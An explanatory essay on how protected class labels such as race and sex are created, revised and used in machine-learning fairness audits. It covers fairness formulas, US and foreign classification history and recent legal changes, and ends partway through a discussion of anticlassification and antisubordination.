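# Protected Class Labels in Machine Learning: Where They Come From, What They Assume and Whether They Can Be Treated as Fixed

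## What a protected class label is and what it means to call it fixed

A protected class label is the entry in a dataset that records which legally protected group a person belongs to, such as "Black" or "female". United States law restricts discrimination on grounds that include race, color, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. People who build models to screen borrowers, job applicants or criminal defendants therefore often want to know how a model treats groups defined by these characteristics, which requires a column recording each person's group. Most methods for measuring fairness in machine learning start from this column and take its contents as given.

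Critics from sociology, and some from computer science, think it is a mistake to treat protected class labels as fixed. They point out that governments drew up the categories, that particular officers, clerks and survey respondents apply them on particular occasions, and that the categories rank people as well as sort them. The debate is mostly about race in the United States, though parts of it also apply to sex. How serious the objection is for fairness methods depends on how they use the label.

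### The label in a fairness calculation

In supervised learning, a programmer fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. For each person, the dataset holds personal data X (income, debts, years in the present job), an outcome Y (whether a borrower repaid) and one or more protected attributes A (race, sex). The model learns to predict Y, and its prediction is written Ŷ. Anyone with the data can then calculate whether the predictions are fair under a given definition. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) sets out three common definitions of fairness, here with A taking only the values 0 and 1.

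- Fairness through unawareness: the model is fair so long as A is not among its inputs, so that Ŷ = f(X) and X does not contain A.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The model gives a favorable prediction to the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). Among people whose true outcome is good, the model gives a favorable prediction to the same share of each group.

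*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) uses "group fairness" to mean only demographic parity, while other authors use it for all criteria that compare groups.

Unawareness is the easiest of these rules to check and probably the weakest. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, did not take race as an input. ProPublica still found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones, though other analysts have disputed this finding. Leaving race out does not prevent such a result, because other inputs can be proxies that carry information about race.

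The two formulas can disagree with each other. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 in each group, and suppose also that we know who would repay. (A real lender never learns this about the people it turns away.)

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 8 | 12 |
| Share of repayers approved | 80% | 80% |
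| Share of all applicants approved | 56% | 44% |

Equal opportunity holds because the model approves 80% of repayers in both groups (48 of 60 in group 0 and 32 of 40 in group 1). It also approves 20% of non-repayers in both groups (8 of 40 and 12 of 60). Demographic parity fails because the model approves 56% of group 0 and 44% of group 1. These rates differ because the groups contain different numbers of repayers. Approved borrowers are also more likely to repay in group 0 (86%) than in group 1 (73%). Carey and Wu explain that the main families of criteria are incompatible unless the groups have equal repayment rates or the model never errs, so a better but still imperfect model would not remove all these gaps.

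Both verdicts, the pass and the fail, assume that column A is right. If a different clerk had recorded ten of the group 1 applicants as group 0, and all ten were repayers whom the model approved, the model would have approved 58 of 70 repayers in group 0 (83%) and 22 of 30 in group 1 (73%), so equal opportunity would fail. The gap in overall approvals would grow from 12 points to 22, even though no loan decision had changed. Ten random errors would have had much less effect. On average they would leave equal opportunity unchanged, because the model approves repayers at the same rate in both groups. Errors become a problem when whoever assigns the label is responding to something that is also related to repayment or approval.

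Benthall and Haynes studied this neglected column. They asked how people assign the labels in A, who protects the groups behind those labels and why, and what the answers mean for the design of systems that their makers call fair. COMPAS was one of their examples. ProPublica took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida. The office sorted people into black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, and marked 343 cases "Other". Researchers then argued for years about the algorithm, but hardly anyone asked how the sheriff's office had decided each person's race.

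### What the law means by a protected class

In everyday legal speech, a protected class is a group that anti-discrimination statutes protect. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, trace the idea to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later federal statutes, and note an ambiguity. Lawyers call race a protected class, which includes everyone, but they also call Black employees a protected class when those employees seek redress. On the strict usage that Berk and colleagues describe, Black workers belong to the protected class only from the time they formally allege discrimination until the dispute ends. Despite the shared name, a protected class label in a dataset differs from this legal status, because every row has a value whether or not anyone has complained.

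Two legal theories rely on the label. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of membership in a protected group, and the key question is intent. Fairness researchers often translate this loosely into unawareness, the rule that a model complies if A is kept out of its inputs. Carey and Wu report Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji's objection that only humans have intent and that a missing variable is a poor substitute for it.

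Disparate impact covers a rule that looks neutral but harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act forbids a practice that excludes Black workers and cannot be shown to relate to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. A disparity alone does not decide a case, because the employer may be able to show a business need. Federal hiring guidelines use the four-fifths rule as a rough screen, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. If the rule applied to loans, the imaginary lender would narrowly fail it, because 44 divided by 56 is about 79%.

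In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, issued a final rule reflecting its view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), no regulator had taken that position in the nearly fifty years since the Act took effect. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October to stop the change, as Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Some states, including California and New Jersey, keep their own strict rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*).

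Employment law has moved in a similar direction. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had asked for its opinion, that the disparate-impact provisions for employment are unconstitutional as the Commission applies them. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, as National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains. Workers can still bring disparate-impact suits themselves, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026).

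The imaginary lender's gap between 56% and 44% might once have led to a federal fair-lending case, but under the Bureau's present reading of the Act, the gap is not by itself a violation. A claim of disparate impact requires a label in column A, or an estimate of one, for everyone who applied, while a claim of intentional discrimination can in principle depend on the race of one applicant.

### What sociologists mean by a constructed category

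Social construction is the thesis that a category exists, and has the content it has, because of social practices and history. A socially constructed category can still be real. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race is constructed and has very material effects. Mortgages are also a human invention, and people can lose their homes if they don't repay them. The thesis also implies that history could have gone differently, so people might yet draw the categories differently or give them less importance.

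Ascription means that someone else assigns a person to a category, as when a police officer fills in a form or an annotator looks at a photograph. Self-identification is the person's own report. Benthall and Haynes treat a racial label of either kind as the record of an event in which somebody classified the person at a certain time and place, for some purpose.

To reify a category is to treat something people made as a natural property of persons, which helps sustain it. A column headed "race", with one value per person and no record of where it came from, makes this easy because it looks just like a column for height. Benthall and Haynes think that even well-meant use of racial labels reifies them, but that ignoring the labels allows racial inequality to reproduce itself.

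Benthall and Haynes also object that fairness research treats race and sex as nominal variables, which are variables whose values are names with no order among them, like blood types. They see each as a system of unequal statuses, with white people at the top of one and men at the top of the other.

### Three senses of "fixed"

Hanna and colleagues accuse the field of treating race "as a fixed attribute". The phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

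Calling a protected class label fixed can mean that the list of categories does not change. In the United States, the census has added and dropped whole racial categories since 1790. Smaller revisions still happen. In May 2026 the CFPB removed "disaggregated" race and ethnicity categories, the finer groups inside the broad ones, from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. A lender that recorded the finer groups before the change and only the broad ones afterward would have data under two different lists. The main evidence against a fixed list comes from histories of official classification. Studies of how researchers merge and drop groups add to this evidence, since the list in a dataset is often shorter than the official one.

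"Fixed" can also mean that a given person stays in the same category. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that one individual's recorded race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found in 2012 that both the race people reported and the race others assigned to them shifted after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Rory Kramer and two co-authors replied in 2016 that measurement error explained the pattern. Benthall and Haynes cite both sides. The dispute matters for the loan example above because random error barely changes the equal-opportunity result, while labels that change with people's circumstances would reclassify exactly those people whose reclassification changes it.

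Racial and ethnic categories vary from place to place, so they are not fixed in the last possible sense, that of meaning the same thing everywhere. Benthall and Haynes draw on Mara Loveman's work on Latin America, where countries with a history of slavery commonly use a Black category and others classify people more by Indigenous descent. A Latin American of European ancestry who moves to the United States becomes "Hispanic" on arrival. Even within the United States, "Hispanic" was a race alongside black and white on the Broward sheriff's list, but an ethnicity that a person of any race could have in the census that Hanna and colleagues compared it with. This kind of variation is a reason not to apply one country's categories to another country's data, and it is part of the case for finding groups locally, from patterns of segregation.

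A single audit needs less of this stability than the criticism might suggest. To compare approval rates among 200 applicants in one month, a lender needs groups that bear on the question and one rule for assigning all 200 applicants to them. The list of groups need not have stayed the same since 1790 or make sense in Brazil. Changes in the list or its meaning begin to matter when someone compares different years, pools records from several agencies or moves a model to a new place. Unreliable assignment is the more pressing worry because it can spoil the result within one dataset. Causal definitions of fairness also require more than the two formulas do. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person's A had been different, so applying it to race takes some account of what being of a different race would involve.

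The complaint about rank would apply even if the lists, assignments and meanings never changed. Benthall and Haynes write, "There is nothing fair about racial categories." If a society built its categories to sort people's chances in life, the groups will tend to differ in income, schooling and arrests, and A will be correlated with Y from the start. In the loan example, that difference is 60 repayers in one group and 40 in the other. Equal opportunity treats it as a fact about the applicants, while demographic parity overrides it regardless of its cause.

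### The critics, and a reply

Sebastian Benthall is a computational social scientist, and Bruce Haynes is a sociologist who studies race. Alex Hanna, Emily Denton, Andrew Smart and Jamila Smith-Loud all worked at Google when they published their critique, which draws on sociology, public health, survey research and critical race theory, which looks for racism in institutions as well as in individuals. Both papers rely on the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who use the term "racial project" for an effort that both interprets what race means and distributes resources along racial lines. Hanna and colleagues consider turning race into a measured variable to be a racial project itself. The computer scientists Carey and Wu make much of the same criticism in their survey of the field, where they fault the habit of putting people into rigid, often binary categories.

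Berk and colleagues take the definition of a protected class "as given". They acknowledge the complicated political history behind it but leave that history to others. This seems reasonable for the list of categories, since a statistician auditing a court cannot change the Civil Rights Act. It is harder to accept for the assignment of people to those categories. Their method, which they test on a random sample of 300,000 people facing charges in a large American city, treats Black offenders as if they were white, so the race on a person's record determines whether the adjustment applies to them.

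The critics do not agree on a remedy. Benthall and Haynes propose using an algorithm to find groups that are segregated from one another and using those groups in place of official racial categories. Hanna and colleagues call it "a grave error" to supplant race in this way. They argue that race already has power in the world and that people would still read the new groups as races, whatever the algorithm called them.

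## How states create and revise racial and sex categories

The values in column A usually come from a government form. An official or legislator first puts a category on the form to count the people in it. Congress or a court then makes some right depend on the category, and other offices copy it to apply the law. People in the category often begin to organize under its name, sometimes to change it. Immigrants from India and their descendants in the United States went through this whole sequence in about sixty years.

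| Year | How the US government classified people from India |
|---|---|
| 1920 | Census-takers recorded "Hindu" as a race, whatever the person's religion |
| 1923 | The Supreme Court ruled that Indians were not white and so could not become citizens |
| 1946 | Congress allowed Indians to become citizens |
| 1950 | The Census Bureau dropped "Hindu" from its list |
| 1970 | The Bureau counted Indians as white |
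| 1977 | Federal standards placed them under "Asian or Pacific Islander" |
| 1980 | The census form offered "Asian Indian" as an answer |

### How "white" became a legal status

The Constitution required the first census to distinguish free from enslaved people, because each slave added three-fifths of a person to a state's count for seats in Congress. It did not require the census to separate white people from other free people. James Madison persuaded Congress to collect more than the minimum, including the ages of white males, according to IASSIST's *Why data on race and ethnicity are collected in the United States*. The 1790 census therefore had columns for free white males, free white females, "all other free persons" and slaves, as Mandapat (2025) describes in *Counting Race*.

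In the same month that it passed the census act, Congress made one of these categories a condition of naturalization. The Naturalization Act of March 26, 1790 offered citizenship to any "free white person" who had lived in the country for two years. In 1870, Congress extended the offer to people of African birth or descent. Immigrants from Asia could now become citizens only by persuading a judge that they were white.

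In November 1922 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, had lived in the United States for twenty years and had studied at the University of California. The Court reasoned that "white" meant Caucasian and that a Japanese man was not Caucasian. Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh from Punjab who had served in the US Army, had a strong claim under that test, since anthropologists of the time classed many Indians as Caucasian. Three months later the Court rejected him too, setting aside the scientific test it had used against Ozawa. Justice George Sutherland, who wrote both opinions, now held that "white" meant what an ordinary American understood by it, which excluded Thind.

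Legislators wrote ineligibility for citizenship into laws that did not mention race. In 1913 California barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland, and in 1924 Congress used much the same phrase to stop most Asians from immigrating. After the *Thind* ruling, government lawyers sued to strip dozens of Indians of their citizenship. Congress removed the last racial limits on naturalization in 1952.

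### Fractions of ancestry and the one-drop rule

The census categories for people of partly African ancestry changed even more often. Benthall and Haynes begin their account of "mulatto" with the 1870 census, but census-takers had used the term since 1850, according to Pew Research Center's *What Census Calls Us* (2020). Some race scientists of the time believed that the children of Black and white parents were biologically inferior, and they wanted figures to prove it. Josiah Nott, an Alabama physician who owned slaves, was among those who lobbied for the category. In 1890 Congress wanted finer distinctions, so census-takers had to sort people into black, mulatto, "quadroon" (one-fourth Black) and "octoroon" (one-eighth or less), mostly by looking at them. The Census Office warned that the figures were misleading.

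Census officials dropped all the mixed categories in 1900, brought "mulatto" back in 1910 and abandoned it for good in 1930. From then on, census-takers had to record anyone with any known Black ancestry as "Negro". This was the one-drop rule, and some states had already written it into law. Virginia had once treated people with less than one-fourth African ancestry as white. It lowered the limit to one-sixteenth in 1910 and to no trace in 1924, so a Virginian with one Black great-great-great-grandparent went from being legally white to legally "colored" that year.

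In Virginia, clerks then applied the rule when they recorded race on birth certificates and decided which couples could have a marriage license. Walter Plecker, the state's registrar of vital statistics, went through old records and relabeled families he suspected of hiding Black ancestry. The Supreme Court had left such definitions to the states in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the ruling that upheld segregation, so a person's legal race could change when they crossed a state line.

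States could also drop a category when the people in it objected. The Census Bureau notes that it counted Mexicans as white until 1930, when it introduced "Mexican" as a race. Mexican American organizations and the Mexican government protested, partly because being classified as white protected the right to become a citizen. The 1940 list in Mixed Race Studies' *US Census Race Categories, 1790-2010* does not include "Mexican".

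### From the census-taker's eye to the respondent's answer

Pew Research Center explains that census-takers commonly decided a person's race through 1950, and that Americans could choose their own from 1960. The reason for the change seems to have been mostly practical, as the Census Bureau was starting to have households fill in their own forms, which saved money and reduced mistakes by census-takers. But it also changed what the label measured, which in 1950 was usually the census-taker's impression and by 1970 was usually the answer of someone in the household.

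The White House ordered a question on Hispanic origin for the 1970 census, and by 1980 the Census Bureau was asking everyone about it. In 2000, people could choose more than one race for the first time. This was a compromise between some parents, who had campaigned for a single "multiracial" box, and civil rights groups, which feared that such a box would shrink the count of Black Americans.

Small changes in how a census designs its questions and codes the answers can produce large changes in the totals, even when the categories stay the same. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design and coding, and some of the rest to real demographic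 change. Anyone who compares a model's performance across these two censuses would be comparing somewhat different groups.

### Civil rights law and Directive 15

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, federal officials began using the old categories to check whether companies were discriminating, for example by turning away Black applicants. From 1966 they required large employers to report how many of their workers were "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American". Schools, hospitals and lenders eventually had to report similar figures, but agencies used different lists of categories and could not easily compare their numbers.

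In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, imposed a common list of racial and ethnic categories in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The list had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and two ethnicities (Hispanic and not Hispanic). OMB (2023) explained that the standard grew in large part out of the government's duty to enforce civil rights laws. *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that people of mixed ancestry went into "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", so their recorded race depended on how others saw them.

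Those who fought discrimination used categories that officials had earlier used to discriminate. Landlords and employers had discriminated along roughly the same lines, so a remedy that used different categories could have missed the people they harmed. In 2000, after people gained the right to mark several races, OMB told civil rights agencies to count anyone who marked white and one minority race as a member of the minority race. This instruction resembles the older one-drop rule, but its purpose was to detect discrimination.

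The new use also changed how people wanted to be classified. Thind had asked the Supreme Court to recognize him as white. In the 1970s the Association of Indians in America lobbied for Indian Americans not to be counted as white, because a group that the government counted as white could not easily document discrimination or qualify for minority programs.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 in 1997. It split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two, let people choose more than one race and made self-identification the preferred method, though observers could still choose a person's category where that was more practical. The next revision, *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), replaced the separate race and ethnicity questions with a single one and made collecting data on detailed subgroups the default. It also added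 "Middle Eastern or North African", which brought the list to seven categories.

The combined question was mainly a response to the many Latinos who had been choosing "Some other race", as Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) explains. Those answers left the government with imprecise data for enforcing anti-discrimination law. Some researchers worried that a single question would blur the distinction between race and ethnicity and hide Latinos who are also Black.

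### Racial formation, and the case of the Middle Eastern category

In *Racial Formation in the United States* (1986), Omi and Winant give a general account of such changes based on "racial formation", the process by which people create, live with, transform and destroy racial categories. This process consists of many competing racial projects, many of which meet within the state. When a movement becomes strong enough to threaten the existing arrangement, officials tend to adopt its moderate demands and resist the rest. This resolves the conflict until the next challenge.

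The Middle Eastern category fits this account well. In 1915 a Syrian immigrant named George Dow convinced a federal appeals court that Syrians were white, which made him eligible for citizenship. His case was a racial project because it used an interpretation of race to claim a resource, in this case citizenship. The 1977 directive kept people from the Middle East and North Africa in the white category. By then eligibility for citizenship no longer depended on being white, and the classification meant that civil rights data did not distinguish them from other white people. Arab American groups spent decades asking for a separate category. The first Trump administration stalled a revision that might have included one, and the Biden administration added it in 2024.

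How many people the box covers depends on who draws its boundary. Estimates for 2024 run from 3.1 to 5.2 million depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language, according to Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*

The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. If OMB had refused the new category, Omi and Winant could have called the refusal a racial project too. The theory is useful for explaining what was at stake in a change to the list, but not for predicting which changes will happen or when.

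### Where the US list stands in late 2026

The 2024 standards remain in force, but few agencies have to follow them yet. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that they still applied but gave agencies more time to comply, and the final deadline is now September 28, 2029. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year to submit their plans. By then, NPR (2025) had reported that Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, acknowledged that officials were considering whether to use the new categories at all. In May the Census Bureau halted its plan to use them in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey.

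In September, the Census Bureau made the more radical proposal to bar questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, which would be the first without them since 1790. The Bureau argues in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the constitutional purpose of the census is to divide seats in Congress among the states, and that the count should be "colorblind". It also says a shorter form could encourage more people to reply.

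Opponents answer that the government needs the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act and draw fair districts. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments submitted before the November 2 deadline. Contreras cites an outside analysis of about 52,000 of them, which found that 86% opposed the overall proposal. People who write to the Bureau are not a random sample, so this is weak evidence of what the public at large thinks. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics for 2030 by April 1, 2027.

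Under the proposal, the Bureau would still ask about race in other surveys, and it could take a person's race from existing government records. It has not said whether such records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, someone other than the respondent would again choose some of the labels, as often happened before 1960. The proposal would also affect lenders that estimate a borrower's race from surname and address, because they use tables that come from the census.

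### Brazil and Mexico

Brazil received far more enslaved Africans than the United States did, but its officials classified people differently. Its first national census, in 1872, had categories for white, black, *pardo* (brown or mixed) and *caboclo* (of Indigenous descent). Brazil had no one-drop rule and, after it abolished slavery in 1888, no system of segregation laws that would have required one. While American officials were eliminating "mulatto", Brazilian officials kept the middle category, which is now the largest. In the 2022 census, 45.3% of Brazilians called themselves *pardo*, 43.5% white and 10.2% black.

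Brazil's Black movement has long argued that *pardos* and blacks suffer similar discrimination and belong to one group. Congress accepted this in a 2010 racial equality law that defines the *negro* population as both together. In 2012 it reserved places at federal universities for *pardos*, blacks and Indigenous people. Here too, a category became more important in law once it was a basis for redress. An auditor who compares loan approvals for Black and white Brazilians has to decide whether to count *pardos* as Black, which increases the group from 10% of the population to about 55%.

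Mexico went further from the American model. After independence, its government told officials to stop recording colonial castes, and for most of the twentieth century census-takers identified Indigenous people by language. A family could therefore leave the category within a generation by raising its children in Spanish. The 2020 census was the first modern one to ask people whether they were of African descent, and about 2.5 million said yes. A dataset built on earlier censuses would have had no value for them in column A.

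### Do the US categories match a division in nature?

This history does not rule out that the categories correspond to something in biology, since astronomers also revise their lists of real objects. Quayshawn Spencer, a philosopher of science, argues in *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014) that the US list does pick out something real. Americans meet OMB's categories on school, job and mortgage forms and generally defer to them, so he concludes that "race" in American usage works like a proper name for one particular set of groups, the five races of the 1997 standard. Whether race is real then depends on whether that set matches a division that biologists have reason to recognize.

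Spencer's evidence comes from *Genetic Structure of Human Populations* (2002), by Noah Rosenberg and colleagues, which examined 377 variable sites in the DNA of 1,056 people from 52 populations. A computer program sorted these people by genetic similarity into as many clusters as the researchers requested, without using information about where anyone came from. With five clusters, the main groups were Africans, East Asians, the peoples of Oceania, Native Americans, and a large group spanning Europe, the Middle East and Central and South Asia. Spencer pairs these with the five official races. He does not claim that the groups differ in intelligence or character, or that the division should matter to policy.

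One objection is that the researchers chose the number of clusters, five. When they requested six, the extra cluster consisted mostly of the Kalash, a small population in northern Pakistan. David Serre and Svante Pääbo argued in 2004 that human genetic variation is largely gradual and that sharp clusters partly reflect where researchers collect samples. Rosenberg and colleagues replied in 2005 with data from 993 genetic markers and found that the clusters persisted, with small jumps in genetic distance at barriers such as oceans and the Himalayas. The clusters seem to be real, but the differences between them are small. In the 2002 data, differences among the major groups accounted for only 3 to 5% of human genetic variation, and differences between people within the same population for 93 to 95%.

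The match also fails for India. OMB classes Indians as Asian, but they fall in the same genetic cluster as Europeans. This mismatch covers well over a billion people. A defender of Spencer could answer that a name can refer to a group even when its users are wrong about some of the members. On that view, though, every Indian American who ticks "Asian" is making a mistake by following the form's instructions. The 2024 revision is also a problem if Americans defer to OMB about what the races are, because OMB now lists seven, with Middle Eastern people separate from white people, and the five clusters no longer match the list.

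The constructionist philosopher Sally Haslanger, who debates Spencer in *What Is Race?* (2019), defines races by social position, as groups that others mark out by supposed ancestry and then treat as superior or inferior. Even if the 1997 list matched genetic clusters perfectly, the clusters could not explain why "white" brought citizenship in 1790 or why Virginia changed its definition in 1924. They also would not determine what anyone should write in column A. African Americans have on average roughly a quarter European ancestry, and the one-drop rule is a large part of why most of them are labeled simply "Black". Spencer may have shown that the 1997 list roughly follows a faint biological pattern, but the label on a particular person's record still depends on social rules.

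### Official redefinitions of sex

Sex is a harder case for the constructionist argument. Its two main categories appear in nearly every society and correspond to a reproductive difference that exists independently of law. Governments still have to decide what counts as evidence of a person's sex, and they have changed their rules. The US State Department began printing sex on passports in the 1970s. It later allowed people to change the entry after surgery, then with a doctor's certificate and, from 2021, on their own declaration. In 2022 it added an "X" option for people who did not want "M" or "F".

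President Trump reversed this on January 20, 2025, with an executive order that defines sex as "an individual's immutable biological classification as either male or female". The order classifies people by whether they belong, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell (female) or the small one (male). Federal forms that ask for sex must offer only these two options and may not ask about gender identity. The administration argues that single-sex spaces such as women's shelters lose their purpose if people can enter them based on self-identification, and that the government needs accurate records. Critics reply that the definition fits some intersex people badly, and that a passport that contradicts its holder's appearance exposes transgender travelers to harassment and violence.

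In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the State Department enforce its rule that passports show sex at birth while a lawsuit against the rule continued. The majority reasoned that sex at birth, like country of birth, is a historical fact that a passport may record. Three justices dissented, stressing the danger to transgender people. The order governs federal agencies, but states set their own rules for birth certificates and driver's licenses, so one person can hold two valid documents that list different sexes.

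The British dispute was about the meaning of "sex" in one statute, the Equality Act 2010. Scottish ministers had set a target for women to make up half the members of public boards, and they counted transgender women who held a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal gender. A campaign group, For Women Scotland, sued. The ministers relied on the Gender Recognition Act 2004, under which a certificate changes a person's gender "for all purposes" unless another law provides otherwise. On April 16, 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the campaigners, holding that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex.

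The judges reasoned that the Act would not make sense otherwise. Its pregnancy provisions, for example, protect women, so they would not cover a pregnant transgender man with a certificate. Service providers would also have to treat transgender people with and without certificates differently, though they usually cannot tell who has one. The judges said it was not their task to settle the public argument over what a woman is. Transgender people are still protected under the separate heading of gender reassignment, and a transgender woman can still claim sex discrimination if an employer mistreats her because he perceives her as a woman. Critics object that the ruling removes much of the certificate's value and leaves its holders unsure which services they may use. The ruling binds courts throughout Great Britain unless Parliament changes the Act.

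The argument about race therefore extends to sex only in part. In both cases officials choose the rule that assigns people to categories, and the choice has legal consequences that carry over from one form to another. But officials have repeatedly changed the list of racial categories, while for sex they have mostly argued about which criterion sorts people into two familiar groups. The choice of criterion also affects far fewer people's labels. About 8,500 people in Britain held gender recognition certificates at the time of the ruling, too few to change most approval rates noticeably. An employer's records from before and after April 2025 may list those people's sex differently under the same heading.

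## Why some attributes are protected, and what fairness formulas assume about them

Governments record many facts about people but prohibit discrimination based on only some of them. A US lender may turn someone down for doing seasonal work but not for being Black or Catholic. Lawyers and philosophers have given several reasons for protecting race and sex, and these reasons have different consequences for how a model should treat people. Fairness formulas include none of these reasons, and their arithmetic is the same whether the attribute A stands for race, sex or eye color.

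### Reasons for protecting an attribute

Legal protection for some attributes is often explained by the idea that people should not suffer for something they cannot change, but this only partly matches what the law protects. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a case about benefits for the husbands of women in the military, four Supreme Court justices compared sex to race because both are immutable and come from "the accident of birth". Religion does not fit this theory, because people can convert, and the Civil Rights Act protects converts as much as those who keep their parents' faith. The theory would also include height and eye color, which adults cannot change and federal law does not protect.

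Some judges have extended the theory to cover traits that people could change but should not have to. The US Board of Immigration Appeals adopted a test like this in 1985 to decide which groups can qualify for asylum. The theory now covers religion, but it also seems to cover political beliefs, which federal law does not protect in private employment. Someone still has to decide which choices are important enough to protect.

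The law often protects race and sex even when they are informative, which counts against another answer, that they are protected because they have nothing to do with merit. Los Angeles once made women in its water and power department pay about 15% more than men into the pension fund, because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but the Supreme Court held the policy illegal in 1978, reasoning that the Civil Rights Act protects individuals and that many women die younger than the average man. This is a difficulty for machine learning, because models predict from similar averages. Among the 200 imaginary loan applicants, group membership helps to predict repayment (60% against 40%), but if the groups were races, the lender still could not use it. Many irrelevant traits are also unprotected. For example, the baseball team someone supports has no bearing on most jobs, but in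 most states a private employer may fire them for it.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen emphasizes social salience, which a group has if being seen as a member affects how people interact in many areas of life. Salience explains why race is protected and eye color is not, and why protected attributes vary between countries. The computer scientist Angelina Wang (2025) notes in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that India protects people against caste discrimination and South Africa protects people with HIV. Genetic information and social class are counterexamples. Congress barred employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information in 2008, although people cannot see each other's genes and rarely base their interactions on them. Social class is very salient, but federal law does not protect it.

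Others argue that the law protects race and sex because societies have used them to mark some people as inferior. This is the best explanation of why Congress passed the Civil Rights Act when it did, but the Act also protects people in groups that were not marked as inferior. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued an Ohio agency that she said had passed her over for promotion in favor of a lesbian. In 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that courts could not demand more evidence from her than from a member of a minority. By contrast, the main federal law on age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 and over, so a 30-year-old rejected as too young has no claim under it.

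No single theory fits the whole list of protected attributes, perhaps because Congress assembled it over decades. Howard Smith, a Virginia segregationist who opposed the Civil Rights Act, added sex to its employment section in a late amendment. Historians still disagree about whether he meant the amendment seriously.

### Which parts of a status the law protects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that everyone has a race and a sex. The phrase "protected groups" can obscure this by suggesting that only some people belong to one. The law has to settle which "characteristics, capacities, freedoms" or other aspects of having a given racial or sex status it protects, and in what ways.

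General Electric's disability plan covered many conditions but not pregnancy. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination, because the plan separated pregnant people from everyone else, a group that included women. Two years later Congress passed a law overriding the decision. The law changed the legal consequences of becoming pregnant, but the company's records would have listed the same people as female before and after it.

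Courts have had the same trouble with race. In 2010 an Alabama company withdrew a job offer from Chastity Jones, a Black woman, when she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2016, reasoning that the Civil Rights Act covers racial traits that people cannot change and that a hairstyle is not one of them. More than twenty states have since passed laws that treat discrimination against such hairstyles as race discrimination. A model that scores video interviews might mark down any applicant with dreadlocks. An auditor could find that Black applicants get lower scores, but to call this discrimination she would need a view about whether hair is part of what the law protects, and she can't get that from column A. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that social meanings like those attached to dreadlocks are part of what makes a race or sex the category it is.

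### Anticlassification and antisubordination

Legal scholars disagree about what discrimination law is for. Some hold the anticlassification view, that it forbids treating people differently by race or sex, no matter who benefits. Others hold the antisubordination view, that it forbids practices that keep a lower-status group down, even if those practices never mention the group. The law professor Owen Fiss gave an influential early statement of the second view in 1976. Segregated schools were discriminatory under both views because they sorted children by race and held Black children back. The two views lead to different conclusions when an institution uses race to help a disadvantaged group, and when a neutral rule harms one.

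New Haven faced this conflict in 2003, when white firefighters did better than others on the fire department's promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by acting on the basis of race without strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Someone who holds the antisubordination view could see the city's decision as removing a barrier.

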